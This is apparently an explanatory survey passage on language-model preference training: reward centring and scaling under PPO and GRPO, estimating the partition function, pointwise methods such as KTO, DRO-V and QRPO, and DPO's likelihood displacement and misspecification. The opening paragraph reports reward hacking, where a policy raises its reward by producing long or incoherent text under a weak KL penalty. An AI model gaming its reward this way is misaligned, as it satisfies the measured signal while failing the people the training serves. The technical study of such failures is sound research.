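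The raw reward did so badly because of reward hacking, with the policy's reward rising while its answers turned into long or incoherent text. The KL weight was only 0.005, which gave the policy a lot of freedom to do this. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the policy's reward but improved its win rate. Capping the raw reward had a similar effect. The 0.1% result shows how badly raw rewards can fail under a weak KL penalty, and a well-tuned version would do better.

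Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest reward seen so far and divides by the range, so its rewards also lie between 0 and 1. Min-max scaling doesn't use a reference response, but it came within four points of PAR. Most of PAR's advantage over the raw reward therefore doesn't depend on per-prompt centring.

Fu and colleagues say the limited range helps because it makes the critic's task easier. They prove that the variance of the critic's target can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.999, the limit is a million, so the proof explains little. The critic's error was, however, lower and steadier with PAR.

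Scale is another likely reason. Min-max scaling is linear, so at any moment in training a per-prompt offset still cancels between responses. It changes the optimal policy only by making the rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty. If rewards span 20 points, the penalty is effectively 20 times as strong. Dividing by the standard deviation is also linear, but it usually shrinks rewards much less because the standard deviation is usually much smaller than the range, and that version collapsed. PAR also strengthens the penalty, because σ has a slope of at most 1/4 and so shrinks every gap to at most a quarter of its size.

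Clipping failed completely even though it keeps rewards within limits, so limiting their range at each moment is evidently not enough. It may have failed because its limits rise with the running mean as the policy's reward rises.

Centring matters once the function is nonlinear. Fu and colleagues compared several S-shaped functions with and without the subtraction, and the centred versions consistently had higher win rates. Plain σ(r) did much worse than PAR even when PAR used a single reference response. Their explanation is that the policy starts as a copy of the model that wrote the references, so centred scores begin near 0, where σ is steepest and learning is fastest. Uncentred rewards may begin on a flat part of the curve. The offset also changes the optimal policy, as it did for the condolence notes, so longer training wouldn't necessarily remove the difference.

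The comparison with the log-sigmoid reward is less clear, because the two rewards differ in both the function and the reference. At high scores, σ and log σ have almost the same slope, about 0.007 at s = 5. They differ at low scores, where log σ stays steep and σ flattens. A higher reference also gives each response a lower score, so the policy can raise its reward further before the curve flattens. Either difference could explain why the log-sigmoid reward didn't prevent hacking here, and Fu and colleagues didn't test them separately.

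They also say PAR has a limited effect on the best model from each run. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. When they trained on the data a second time, the win rate fell with min-max scaling but stayed high with PAR.

### Why GRPO has less to gain

GRPO has no critic. For each response in a group, it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A reference reward b(x) is part of every reward in the group and of their mean, so it cancels exactly:

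(r_i − b(x)) − mean(r − b(x)) = r_i − mean(r).

Subtracting a reference response's reward leaves every step unchanged in GRPO, but only the average step in PPO. GRPO's baseline, the group mean, includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled response. Han and Hu show that this does no harm when the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Compared with using the mean of the other responses' rewards, it only multiplies the step by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, and a higher learning rate makes up for that.

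Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards as well, so any linear transformation has no effect. A nonlinear one still changes the spacing between responses, as in this group of four:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score s | −1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| GRPO's value using s | −0.93 | −0.56 | −0.19 | 1.67 |
| GRPO's value using σ(s) | −1.31 | −0.46 | 0.39 | 1.38 |

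With raw scores, one extreme response raises the mean, and training makes response 3 less likely even though it beats the reference 73% of the time. With σ, training makes it more likely. But dividing by the standard deviation undoes some of the flattening that protects against reward hacking. σ turns scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 into probabilities less than 0.01 apart, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation spreads them out again, from −1.64 to 0.91.

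Fu and colleagues' second set of experiments, on a dialogue dataset with GPT-5-nano as judge, fits this account. PAR sometimes prevented a collapse with methods that use a critic. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with raw rewards but stayed stable with PAR. Under A2C, a simpler critic-based method, Gemma2-2B's final win rate was 40% with raw rewards and about 74% with PAR.

The differences were smaller under GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B finished at 52% with raw rewards and 62% with PAR, while Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw rewards, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that PAR helps largely by keeping the critic stable. The exact cancellation of the reference and the rescaling within each group probably also reduce the differences.

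A reference response can still be useful in GRPO-style training when the reward model can only compare two responses. In *RRC* (2026), the reward is the probability that a language model judge prefers the sampled response to a reference. The current policy generates the reference by picking the most likely token at each step, so the reference changes as the policy does. Comparing the two responses supplies the score that the group calculation needs, since there is no raw reward to centre.

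## What do methods do when the partition function does not cancel?

DPO can ignore the soft value V(x) because both responses in a training pair share it. Much feedback comes one response at a time, however. A user clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, or a program checks the solution to a maths problem. A *pointwise* objective, which trains on the level of a single response, needs the full identity for the optimal policy:

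r(x,y) − V(x) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

With only one response, V(x) does not cancel, so a training method needs either its value or a way to avoid using it. In the earlier example, with β = 1, V(x) was 2.90 on prompt A and 0.49 on prompt B. A reward of 2 should therefore make a response 4.5 times as likely as it is under the reference policy on B, but less than half as likely on A.

The simplest pointwise loss is the squared difference between the two sides:

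( r(x,y) − V(x) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )².

Richemond and colleagues argue for training on feedback about single responses because it is cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. Matrenok and colleagues add that comparisons discard information. If both responses in a pair are better than what the policy usually generates, a pairwise loss may still make one of them less likely.

### Why V(x) is hard to estimate

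The definition of V(x) suggests a direct estimate: sample responses from the reference policy, average exp(r/β), take the logarithm and multiply by β. Matrenok and colleagues calculate the noise in this estimate when the rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a large number of samples n, the estimate has a standard deviation of

(β/√n) · √( exp(σ²/β²) − 1 ).

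With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, exp(σ²/β²) is e¹⁰⁰. Matrenok and colleagues conclude that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt, although e¹⁰⁰ is closer to 10⁴³.

The exponential gives high rewards so much weight that Z(x) comes almost entirely from responses about 10 standard deviations above the mean. The reference policy produces a response that good about once in 10²³ samples. The true V(x) is 5 points above the mean reward, but an estimate from eight samples would typically be about 1.2 points above the mean, and an estimate from a million samples about 3.5 points above.

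This figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Real rewards may not follow a normal curve that far out, and a reward with an upper limit can't. The noise also depends on the ratio of σ to β. If σ were 0.1 instead of 1, ten samples would give V(x) to within about 0.04.

Rewards of 0 and 1 make the estimate much easier. Brantley and colleagues estimated V(x) for maths problems from eight samples with β = 0.5. For a problem that the reference policy solves half the time, the typical error is then about 0.13. They then trained the policy with β = 0.001, at which V(x) for that problem would be 0.999 instead of 0.72. This mismatch does little harm because they trained on fresh samples from the current policy, where a per-prompt constant does not change the average update. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 76.2% of the MATH500 problems, against 74.4% with PPO and 73.2% with GRPO, in about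 half the training time. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) applies the same kind of estimate to responses from an older copy of the policy, where errors in V(x) no longer cancel as fully.

Moonshot trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models with a cruder substitute for V(x), the average reward of the sampled responses. This average is close to V(x) when β is large. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where β is small.

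If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and β is 0.1, V(x) is 0.70. A correct answer should then become 20 times as likely, the most possible when starting from 5%. If the average reward of 0.05 replaces V(x), a correct answer should instead become about 13,000 times as likely. No policy can reach that target, so training produces a compromise. The success rate rises to 57% instead of 99.9%, even with unlimited samples.

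Xu and colleagues prove that this compromise is the exact optimum of a different objective, which adds a second penalty on large changes in probability. The extra penalty has the most effect on prompts with a low average reward. They consider this an advantage because it makes training less sensitive to errors from small samples. The method outperformed GRPO in their maths experiments.

The compromise changes what the implicit reward measures. On every problem, a correct answer has a reward 1 point higher than a wrong one, but after this training the gap in implicit reward is 0.32 on the problem above and 0.57 on one that the policy solved half the time before training. A poor substitute for V(x) can therefore distort the gaps as well as the levels.

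### Cancelling V(x) within a group

If the data contain two scored responses to a prompt, V(x) cancels as it does in DPO. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, apply the squared loss to the difference between the responses:

( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) − β · [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) ] )².

REBEL's loss uses the size of the reward gap, whereas DPO uses only which response won. The target change in log-odds is therefore ten times as large for a gap of 3 as for a gap of 0.3. REBEL can run in rounds, using each round's final policy as the next round's reference policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it outperformed PPO and DPO at summarising Reddit posts with a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

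Gao and colleagues show that if the implicit reward perfectly fits the reward difference between every pair of responses, it equals r(x,y) + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, c(x) must be −V(x), so in theory fitting these differences is enough to determine the implicit reward.

A real dataset has only a few responses per prompt, and the differences between their rewards don't determine how much each response's probability should change. Suppose two responses differ by 0.5 in reward and β is 0.1. The loss is zero once the odds between them have shifted by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, in favor of the better one. The better response could become about 12 times as likely and the worse one about 12 times less likely. The better response could also stay equally likely while the worse one becomes 148 times less likely, or both could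 become less likely. The loss is the same whether the rewards were 3 and 2.5 or −2 and −2.5, so the policy can't learn from it whether both responses were good or both were bad.

*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) also removes the scale. Like GRPO, it samples a group of responses from the current policy. It computes each response's reward and log-ratio, standardises both within the group, where GRPO standardises only the rewards, and trains the policy to make the two match. Subtracting the mean removes V(x), and dividing by the standard deviation removes β.

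Wang proves that the optimal policy for any β has zero loss, and that any policy with zero loss is optimal for some β(x), which may differ between prompts. This β(x) is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by that of the log-ratios. Wang describes it as a penalty that adapts to each prompt. But the formula holds for every policy with zero loss, so the policy that training reaches must depend on where training starts and how it proceeds.

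Log-ratio gaps therefore can't be compared across prompts without knowing β(x). A log-ratio gap of 2 is a reward gap of 0.2 where β(x) is 0.1, and a reward gap of 1 where β(x) is 0.5.

GIFT learned faster than GRPO on maths problems and did better on problems it had not seen. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 48.8%, compared with 35.3% for GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 61.4% and 53.1%. GIFT's answers were also much longer, averaging 4,291 against GRPO's 2,203 with the smaller model, so the comparison depends on the length correction working well.

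### Using one constant for every prompt

When each prompt has only one response, methods cannot average over a group of responses. UNA, an earlier method that Wang builds on, drops the V(x) term, in effect setting it to 0 for every prompt. Two other methods estimate a constant from many prompts.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses relative to a *reference point*. KTO assigns the value σ(r̂(x,y) − z) to a response that users liked and σ(z − r̂(x,y)) to one they disliked, where z is the reference point, and training raises these values.

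In KTO's theory, z is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) on the prompt, which is the average implicit reward of the policy's responses. This would be a valid zero point for each prompt because, for the optimal policy, V(x) cancels and r̂(x,y) − z equals the response's reward minus the policy's average reward. For example, the good answer to prompt B would score 1.51 − 0.41 = 1.10, which equals its reward of 2 minus the average of 0.90.

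Computing that average requires sampling from the policy throughout training, which Ethayarajh and colleagues consider too slow. They instead pair each prompt in a small batch with a response to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with 0. They use the result as z for every prompt in the batch, and acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

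In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) train the policy as a classifier that predicts whether a user liked a response. Their method, BCO, computes the predicted chance as σ(r̂(x,y) − δ), with one shift δ for all prompts. They prove that the classifier's loss on a liked and a disliked response to the same prompt is always higher than the DPO loss on that pair, so lowering the classifier's loss also limits the DPO loss.

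The two losses are closest when δ is the midpoint of the two implicit rewards. For the optimal policy, that midpoint is −1.40 on prompt A and 0.51 on prompt B. Thumbs-up data don't come in pairs, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average implicit reward of all liked responses and the average for all disliked ones. In Jung and colleagues' tests on paired data, adding this shift improved results for both models and both datasets.

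Liked and disliked responses often come from different kinds of prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of the liked responses will be to writing prompts and most of the disliked ones to coding prompts. BCO corrects for this by giving more weight to disliked responses whose prompts resemble those of the liked ones. This balances the mix of prompts, but all prompts still share one δ.

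To see what a shared constant does, suppose we train on prompts A and B with the squared loss, using responses drawn from the reference policy. In place of V(x) we use 1.70 on both prompts, the average of 2.90 and 0.49. With β = 1, the best fit is:

| Prompt | Response | Correct target for r̂ | Target with shared constant | Optimal probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 0.10 | 1.30 | 99.4% | 98.5% |
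| A | Bad | −2.90 | −1.70 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| B | Good | 1.51 | 0.30 | 45% | 83% |
| B | Bad | −0.49 | −1.70 | 55% | 17% |

The policy moves too little on A and much too far on B. The constant is too high for B, so training lowers the bad answer's probability too much. The lost probability goes to the good answer because the example has only two responses. In a language model, it could go to other responses, including worse ones.

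The gaps are wrong too. The rewards differ by 3 on A and by 2 on B, but the fitted implicit rewards differ by 1.96 on A and 3.77 on B. KTO and BCO use different losses, so their numbers would differ, but their zeros are misplaced in the same way whenever V(x) varies between prompts.

KTO works fairly well despite this. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored responses, and tested it on the GSM8K maths problems. It solved 53.5% of them when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with DPO. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's result to 49.5%. KTO's data included both responses to each prompt, which may have limited the damage from a misplaced zero, but KTO still reached 50.0% with only one response per prompt.

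Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to look beyond comparisons. Rewards that differ only by a per-prompt offset are equivalent in DPO, but they imply different human values if the reference point stays fixed. With z = 0, model A's rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for the condolence notes become values of 0.62 and 0.38. Model B's rewards of 3.5 and 2.5 become 0.97 and 0.92, which implies that a reader would be happy with either note. Comparisons between the notes can't show which model is right.

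The argument is right that preference data leave out the level of a response's reward, but KTO doesn't recover it. The theorem requires a reference point that stays fixed when the rewards shift, and an average of the rewards would shift with them. KTO also stores what it learns in the policy's probabilities, which allow only one implicit reward for each set of equivalent rewards, so the policy alone can't represent the information about level that a thumbs-up contains.

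### Learning V(x) with a second network

Richemond and colleagues' method, DRO-V, trains one network as the policy and another to predict the level, V(x), from the prompt. Both minimise the squared pointwise loss over a fixed dataset in which each response has a score.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and the true soft value are the only pair that minimises the loss, provided the data can include every response the reference policy can produce. The loss is zero only if the identity holds for every response, and only one value of V(x) then makes the policy's probabilities sum to one. The policy and value networks can therefore train together without a constraint linking them. No real dataset covers every response, so in practice the result also depends on how well the networks generalise.

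V(x) looks like an ordinary baseline here, but leaving it out would do more than add noise. A baseline drops out of the average step only when the responses come from the current policy, and DRO-V's data come from elsewhere. Suppose the policy writes the warm and the curt condolence note half the time each, but only 20% of the notes in the dataset are warm. As before, the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the warm note. Under model B's rewards of 3.5 and 2.5, the average step without V(x) is

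0.2 · 3.5 · 0.5 − 0.8 · 2.5 · 0.5 = −0.65.

Training would make the warm note less likely, even though it has the higher reward, because the curt note appears more often and its reward is also positive. At β = 0.5, V(x) is 3.22. Subtracting it changes the warm note's reward to 0.28 and the curt note's to −0.72. The average step becomes +0.32, which makes the warm note more likely.

Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from an inaccurate V(x). The error in the policy's log-probabilities is at most 2/β times the largest value of

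| (V_fit(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) |,

where μ is the policy that wrote the data and V_fit(x) is the value that would best fit the trained policy. The bound is zero if the data come from the trained policy itself, and it grows as β shrinks. A single constant for the whole dataset gives the optimal policy if V(x) happens to be the same on every prompt.

DRO-V won 63.4% of comparisons against KTO on UltraFeedback with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one, with Google's PaLM 2 as judge. DRO-V had the advantage of training on the numerical scores, while KTO used only whether each score was above the batch average. The models are also small by current standards, and the lead was narrower for the larger one.

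A comparison between versions of DRO-V is more direct evidence that V(x) should vary by prompt. In a shorter training run, the version with a separate V(x) for each prompt beat the starting model 76.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the version with one value for all prompts. Giving V(x) its own network mattered even more, as the win rate fell to 55.5% when V(x) and the policy shared a network.

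A learned V(x) can also be informative in itself. For rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *Beyond Normalization* (2026) derives that the success rate of the policy that generated the data equals the fitted β · log Z(x) minus β times the trained policy's divergence from that policy. The fitted value therefore approximates the success rate while the two policies are close, and the paper proposes using it to schedule training by difficulty.

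### Making the partition function known

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that V(x) has the same known value on every prompt. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces the reward of a response with its percentile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, much as *InfAlign* does. If the original rewards are continuous, the percentiles of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly over that scale, whatever the prompt. Averaging exp(t/β) over all t from 0 to 1 gives

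Z = β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 ).

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and V is 0.77. QRPO trains each response's implicit reward towards its percentile minus this number:

| Percentile among reference responses | Target implicit reward | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100th | 0.23 | 10 times as likely |
| 90th | 0.13 | 3.7 times as likely |
| 77th | 0 | None |
| 50th | −0.27 | 15 times less likely |
| 0th | −0.77 | 2,200 times less likely |

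At β = 0.1, only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses should become more likely. At β = 0.01, only the top 5% should. In Matrenok and colleagues' data, the preferred responses were at the 91st percentile on average and the rejected ones at the 45th. As expected from the table, at β = 0.1 the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely.

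QRPO uses both a reference policy and reference responses. Its implicit reward still measures the policy against the reference policy, but the reference responses to each prompt determine what a value of zero means. The developer samples and scores these responses before training.

A percentile is much easier to estimate than Z(x) because no single response can dominate it. With ten reference responses, the estimate for a median response has a standard deviation of 0.16. Other functions of the percentile also give a known partition function. For example, converting the percentiles to a standard normal distribution makes V exactly 5 at β = 0.1, the case in which direct sampling would need about 10⁴³ responses.

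With few reference responses, the formula for Z is only approximate. Matrenok and colleagues used one reference response per prompt for their main results on one dataset and three on the other. With only one, the estimated percentile can only be 0 or 1. If that response is a median one, V is about 0.93 at β = 0.1 instead of 0.77, and it varies between prompts depending on which response was sampled. More reference responses improved the results when the training responses came from the reference policy, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model, whose responses mostly rank near the top anyway.

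Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference policy. They trained 225 models with each method and used the same reward model for all four. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the best model from each method.

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
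| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO led on Llama, with a smaller margin over SimPO than over the other methods, and was about level with the best alternative on Mistral. On LeetCode problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, it averaged 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. Its best chat results came from very small values of β, such as 0.0003. At that value, with exact percentiles, only about one reference response in 400 would have a positive target. The results therefore show that QRPO trains well, but they are weaker evidence of how well its zero works at moderate values of β.

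After an exact fit at β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 0.13 means that a response is at the 90th percentile of the reference policy's responses, whatever the prompt. Implicit rewards can therefore be compared across prompts as ranks, but not as measures of quality. If the reference policy answers one prompt superbly and another terribly, its 90th-percentile responses to both get the same score. Differences between implicit rewards also can't be read as log-odds of preference anymore, because ranks don't show how far apart the underlying rewards are.

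The method also needs continuous rewards. When rewards can take only a few values, as when answers are marked right or wrong, many responses tie and the percentiles are no longer evenly spread. Z then differs between prompts again, and Matrenok and colleagues estimate it from how often each reward occurs.

Percentiles also become less informative as the policy improves, because most of its responses score above nearly all the reference responses. Matrenok and colleagues suggest replacing the reference policy with the improved one and training again. The same score then means a rank among a stronger model's responses, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable, even on the same prompt.

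## Do trained DPO models have implicit rewards that behave as the theory says?

The identity r̂ = r − V(x) holds for the optimal policy. A trained policy satisfies it only if training sets the right gaps in implicit reward between all the responses the policy could write, but preference data usually contain just two responses per prompt. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between those two, so the data don't show how either compares with unrated responses.

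*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three responses. The reference policy writes A 40% of the time, and B and C 30% each. Raters prefer B to A, and nobody rates C. The table adds three policies that training on this comparison at β = 0.5 could produce. In all three, B's implicit reward is 1 point higher than A's, so they have the same DPO loss, 0.31.

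| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | r̂ of A | r̂ of B | r̂ of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C unchanged | 10.7% | 59.3% | 30% | −0.66 | 0.34 | 0 |
| C more likely | 1.1% | 5.9% | 93% | −1.81 | −0.81 | 0.57 |
| C less likely | 14.5% | 80.5% | 5% | −0.51 | 0.49 | −0.90 |

The implicit rewards of A and B are each 1.15 lower under the policy that makes C more likely than under the one that leaves C unchanged. Both policies have the same loss, even though the one that makes C more likely leaves B, the preferred response, a fifth as likely as it was before training.

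If A has reward 0 and B has reward 1, the three policies are exactly optimal when C has reward 0.66, 2.38 and −0.39 respectively. The levels of A and B therefore depend on a judgement about C that no rater made.

Even the requirement that probabilities sum to one hardly constrains the log-ratios of a pair of long responses. Two 200-token responses may together have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ under the reference policy. Both log-ratios could fall by 10, which lowers each implicit reward by 1 at β = 0.1, without noticeably changing the total probability of all other responses.

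### Why preferred responses become less likely

*Likelihood displacement* occurs when the probability of the preferred response falls along with that of the rejected one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that discuss it. Displacement can be the right result. If C really were worth 2.38, B should become less likely, because the reference policy often writes something better. But the lost probability can also go to bad responses, which *3D-Properties* (2024) calls the "dispersion effect on unseen responses". The risk is greatest where few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several findings that DPO tends to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning.

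Im and colleagues attribute displacement to the partition function. They argue that because Z(x) cancels from the DPO loss, training does nothing to keep it at 1. In their illustration, training lowers the likelihoods of responses A and B and leaves C's unchanged, so the total drops below 1. Dividing by this smaller total then raises C's probability.

A language model can't behave like this. Its last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, as Im and colleagues themselves note, so C's probability has to rise whenever the combined probability of A and B falls. The partition function of the implicit reward is 1 for every policy in the table, with or without displacement, so it can't explain the difference between them.

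A weaker version of the claim holds. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, the three trained policies correspond to soft values V(x) of 0.66, 1.81 and 0.51. Displacement is then a mistake if the policy's implied V(x) is higher than the true one. The abstract of *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, another version of the same work, is closer to this reading, because it attributes the problem only "in part" to a mismatch between the partition functions of the learned and the optimal model. But the data don't determine the true V(x), so adding a V(x) term to the loss wouldn't supply it.

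### Penalising changes in the pair's total

Im and colleagues' remedy, N-DPO, adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · ( log( (π̄(y_w|x) + π̄(y_l|x)) / (π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x)) ) )².

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and π̄ is the response's probability raised to the power 1/length, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. N-DPO makes the same length adjustment in the DPO part of the loss.

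Without the length adjustment, the penalty would favour the policy in the table that leaves C at 30%. The adjusted penalty in practice limits drift in typical token probabilities, and no longer holds the pair's combined probability constant. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and training moves π̄ from 0.5 to 0.55 for the preferred one and from 0.5 to 0.45 for the rejected one. The sum of the two π̄ values is still 1, so the penalty is zero, but the preferred response has become about 190 million times as likely as it was before training.

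Im and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained for one pass through UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and how often the length-adjusted implicit reward ranked new UltraFeedback pairs correctly.

| Method | Win rate | Benchmark change, in points | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
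| Before training | 18.8% | – | – |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.25 | 74.7% |
| N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.04 | 77.2% |
| SimPO | 26.7% | +1.14 | 76.2% |
| SimPO with the penalty | 25.5% | +3.69 | 75.8% |

N-DPO kept the preferred responses about as likely as they had been before training. Its win rate was 15% higher than DPO's in relative terms, although the abstract gives the gain as more than 20%. With SimPO, the penalty improved benchmark scores but lowered the win rate slightly.

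Removing the penalty while keeping the length adjustment made N-DPO worse, so the penalty itself helps. That doesn't confirm the partition-function explanation, because limiting drift could help regardless of what causes the drift.

After DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drop for a single token in each response was typically about 10. At β = 0.1, a drop of that size lowers the response's implicit reward by 1.

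### Likelihood underdetermination

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, give an explanation that doesn't require Z(x) to change. Adding the same amount to both responses' log-probabilities doesn't change the DPO loss, a problem they call *likelihood underdetermination*. Once the gap is large, the training signal almost vanishes, so training does little to raise the probabilities again if they have fallen. They expect falls to be more common than rises because the model starts out giving both responses far more probability than it gives meaningless text, and further training tends to erode what it learned earlier.

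They locate the cause by splitting the loss in two. If the data covered all comparisons between responses drawn from some distribution, the DPO loss would have the same gradient as

−β · E[ w(y) · log π(y|x) ] + ½ · E[ KL( ½ ‖ σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)) ) ].

The weight w(y) is the average chance that y beats another response, minus one half, so the first term makes frequent winners more likely and frequent losers less likely. The divergence in the second term is between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)). It is zero when the two implicit rewards are equal, so it pulls implicit rewards towards each other.

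The second term doesn't involve preferences, so a developer could compute it over every response the model might write. Standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it constrains only the gap. Guo and colleagues prove that extending it to all responses also determines the levels, provided an optimal policy exists. The probabilities of all unrated responses then change by the same factor, those of preferred responses by a larger factor, and those of rejected responses by a smaller one.

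This rules out displacement when a prompt has one preferred response. The average factor under the reference policy is always 1, and the preferred response has the largest factor, so its factor must be above 1.

Summing over every possible response is impossible, so the paper's method, PRO, treats all unrated responses as one. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the rated responses, which DPO already computes. PRO did about as well as DPO or better in the paper's experiments. But the levels it produces depend on the assumption that all unrated responses should be treated the same. That is a reasonable default for training, but it doesn't show whether C is better or worse than B.

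Neither account fully explains why displacement is greater for some pairs than for others. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, several studies attribute displacement to pairs whose two responses are very similar, although they measure similarity in different ways. This is plausible, since training a network to make one response less likely tends to make close variants less likely too.

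### When the network can't represent the reward

Underdetermination means that many policies fit the training pairs equally well. DPO is *misspecified* when no policy the network can represent has implicit rewards that match the raters' preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that DPO then finds the available implicit reward that best predicts the raters' choices, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data.

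The paper's example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1, so making the first more likely always makes the second less likely. The reference policy has θ = 0. Almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 10, training therefore sets θ to about 0.1, which gives these values:

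| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Trained probability | r̂ in theory, r − V(x) | r̂ after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Second | 3 | 33.3% | 30.1% | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| Third | 1 | 33.3% | 33.2% | −1.03 | −0.03 |

After training, the gap in implicit reward between the first and third responses is correct, but the best response has the lowest implicit reward. The policy's average reward falls from 2 to 1.97, and more data in the same proportions wouldn't help. Reinforcement learning with the true reward would move θ in the other direction and make the second response more likely.

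In theory, r − r̂ equals V(x), here 2.03, for every response to the prompt. After this training, it is 1.03 for the first and third responses and 4.03 for the second. Adding a per-prompt constant to these implicit rewards can't recover the original rewards, so the gaps between responses are wrong as well as the levels.

The example is deliberately small, and the paper's analysis applies when β is large. Language models have billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so some misspecification is likely. A network can fit every training pair and still be unable to get the gaps right for all other pairs. The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss to make up for what the policy can't express, and it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

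### How well implicit rewards rank answers

Most tests of implicit rewards measure *accuracy*, the share of new pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. In 2024, Lin, Seto and colleagues reported in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that implicit reward models generalise less well than ordinary (explicit) ones.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated why. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models and three training runs.

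| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
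| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit models when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, they did about as well or better, so they aren't simply weaker versions of the explicit models.

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how a training step on one response affects others. An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, so raising one response's score also raises the scores of responses with similar representations, even if they use different words. An implicit model computes its score from the probabilities of the response's specific tokens, and making one token more likely makes its alternatives, including synonyms, less likely.

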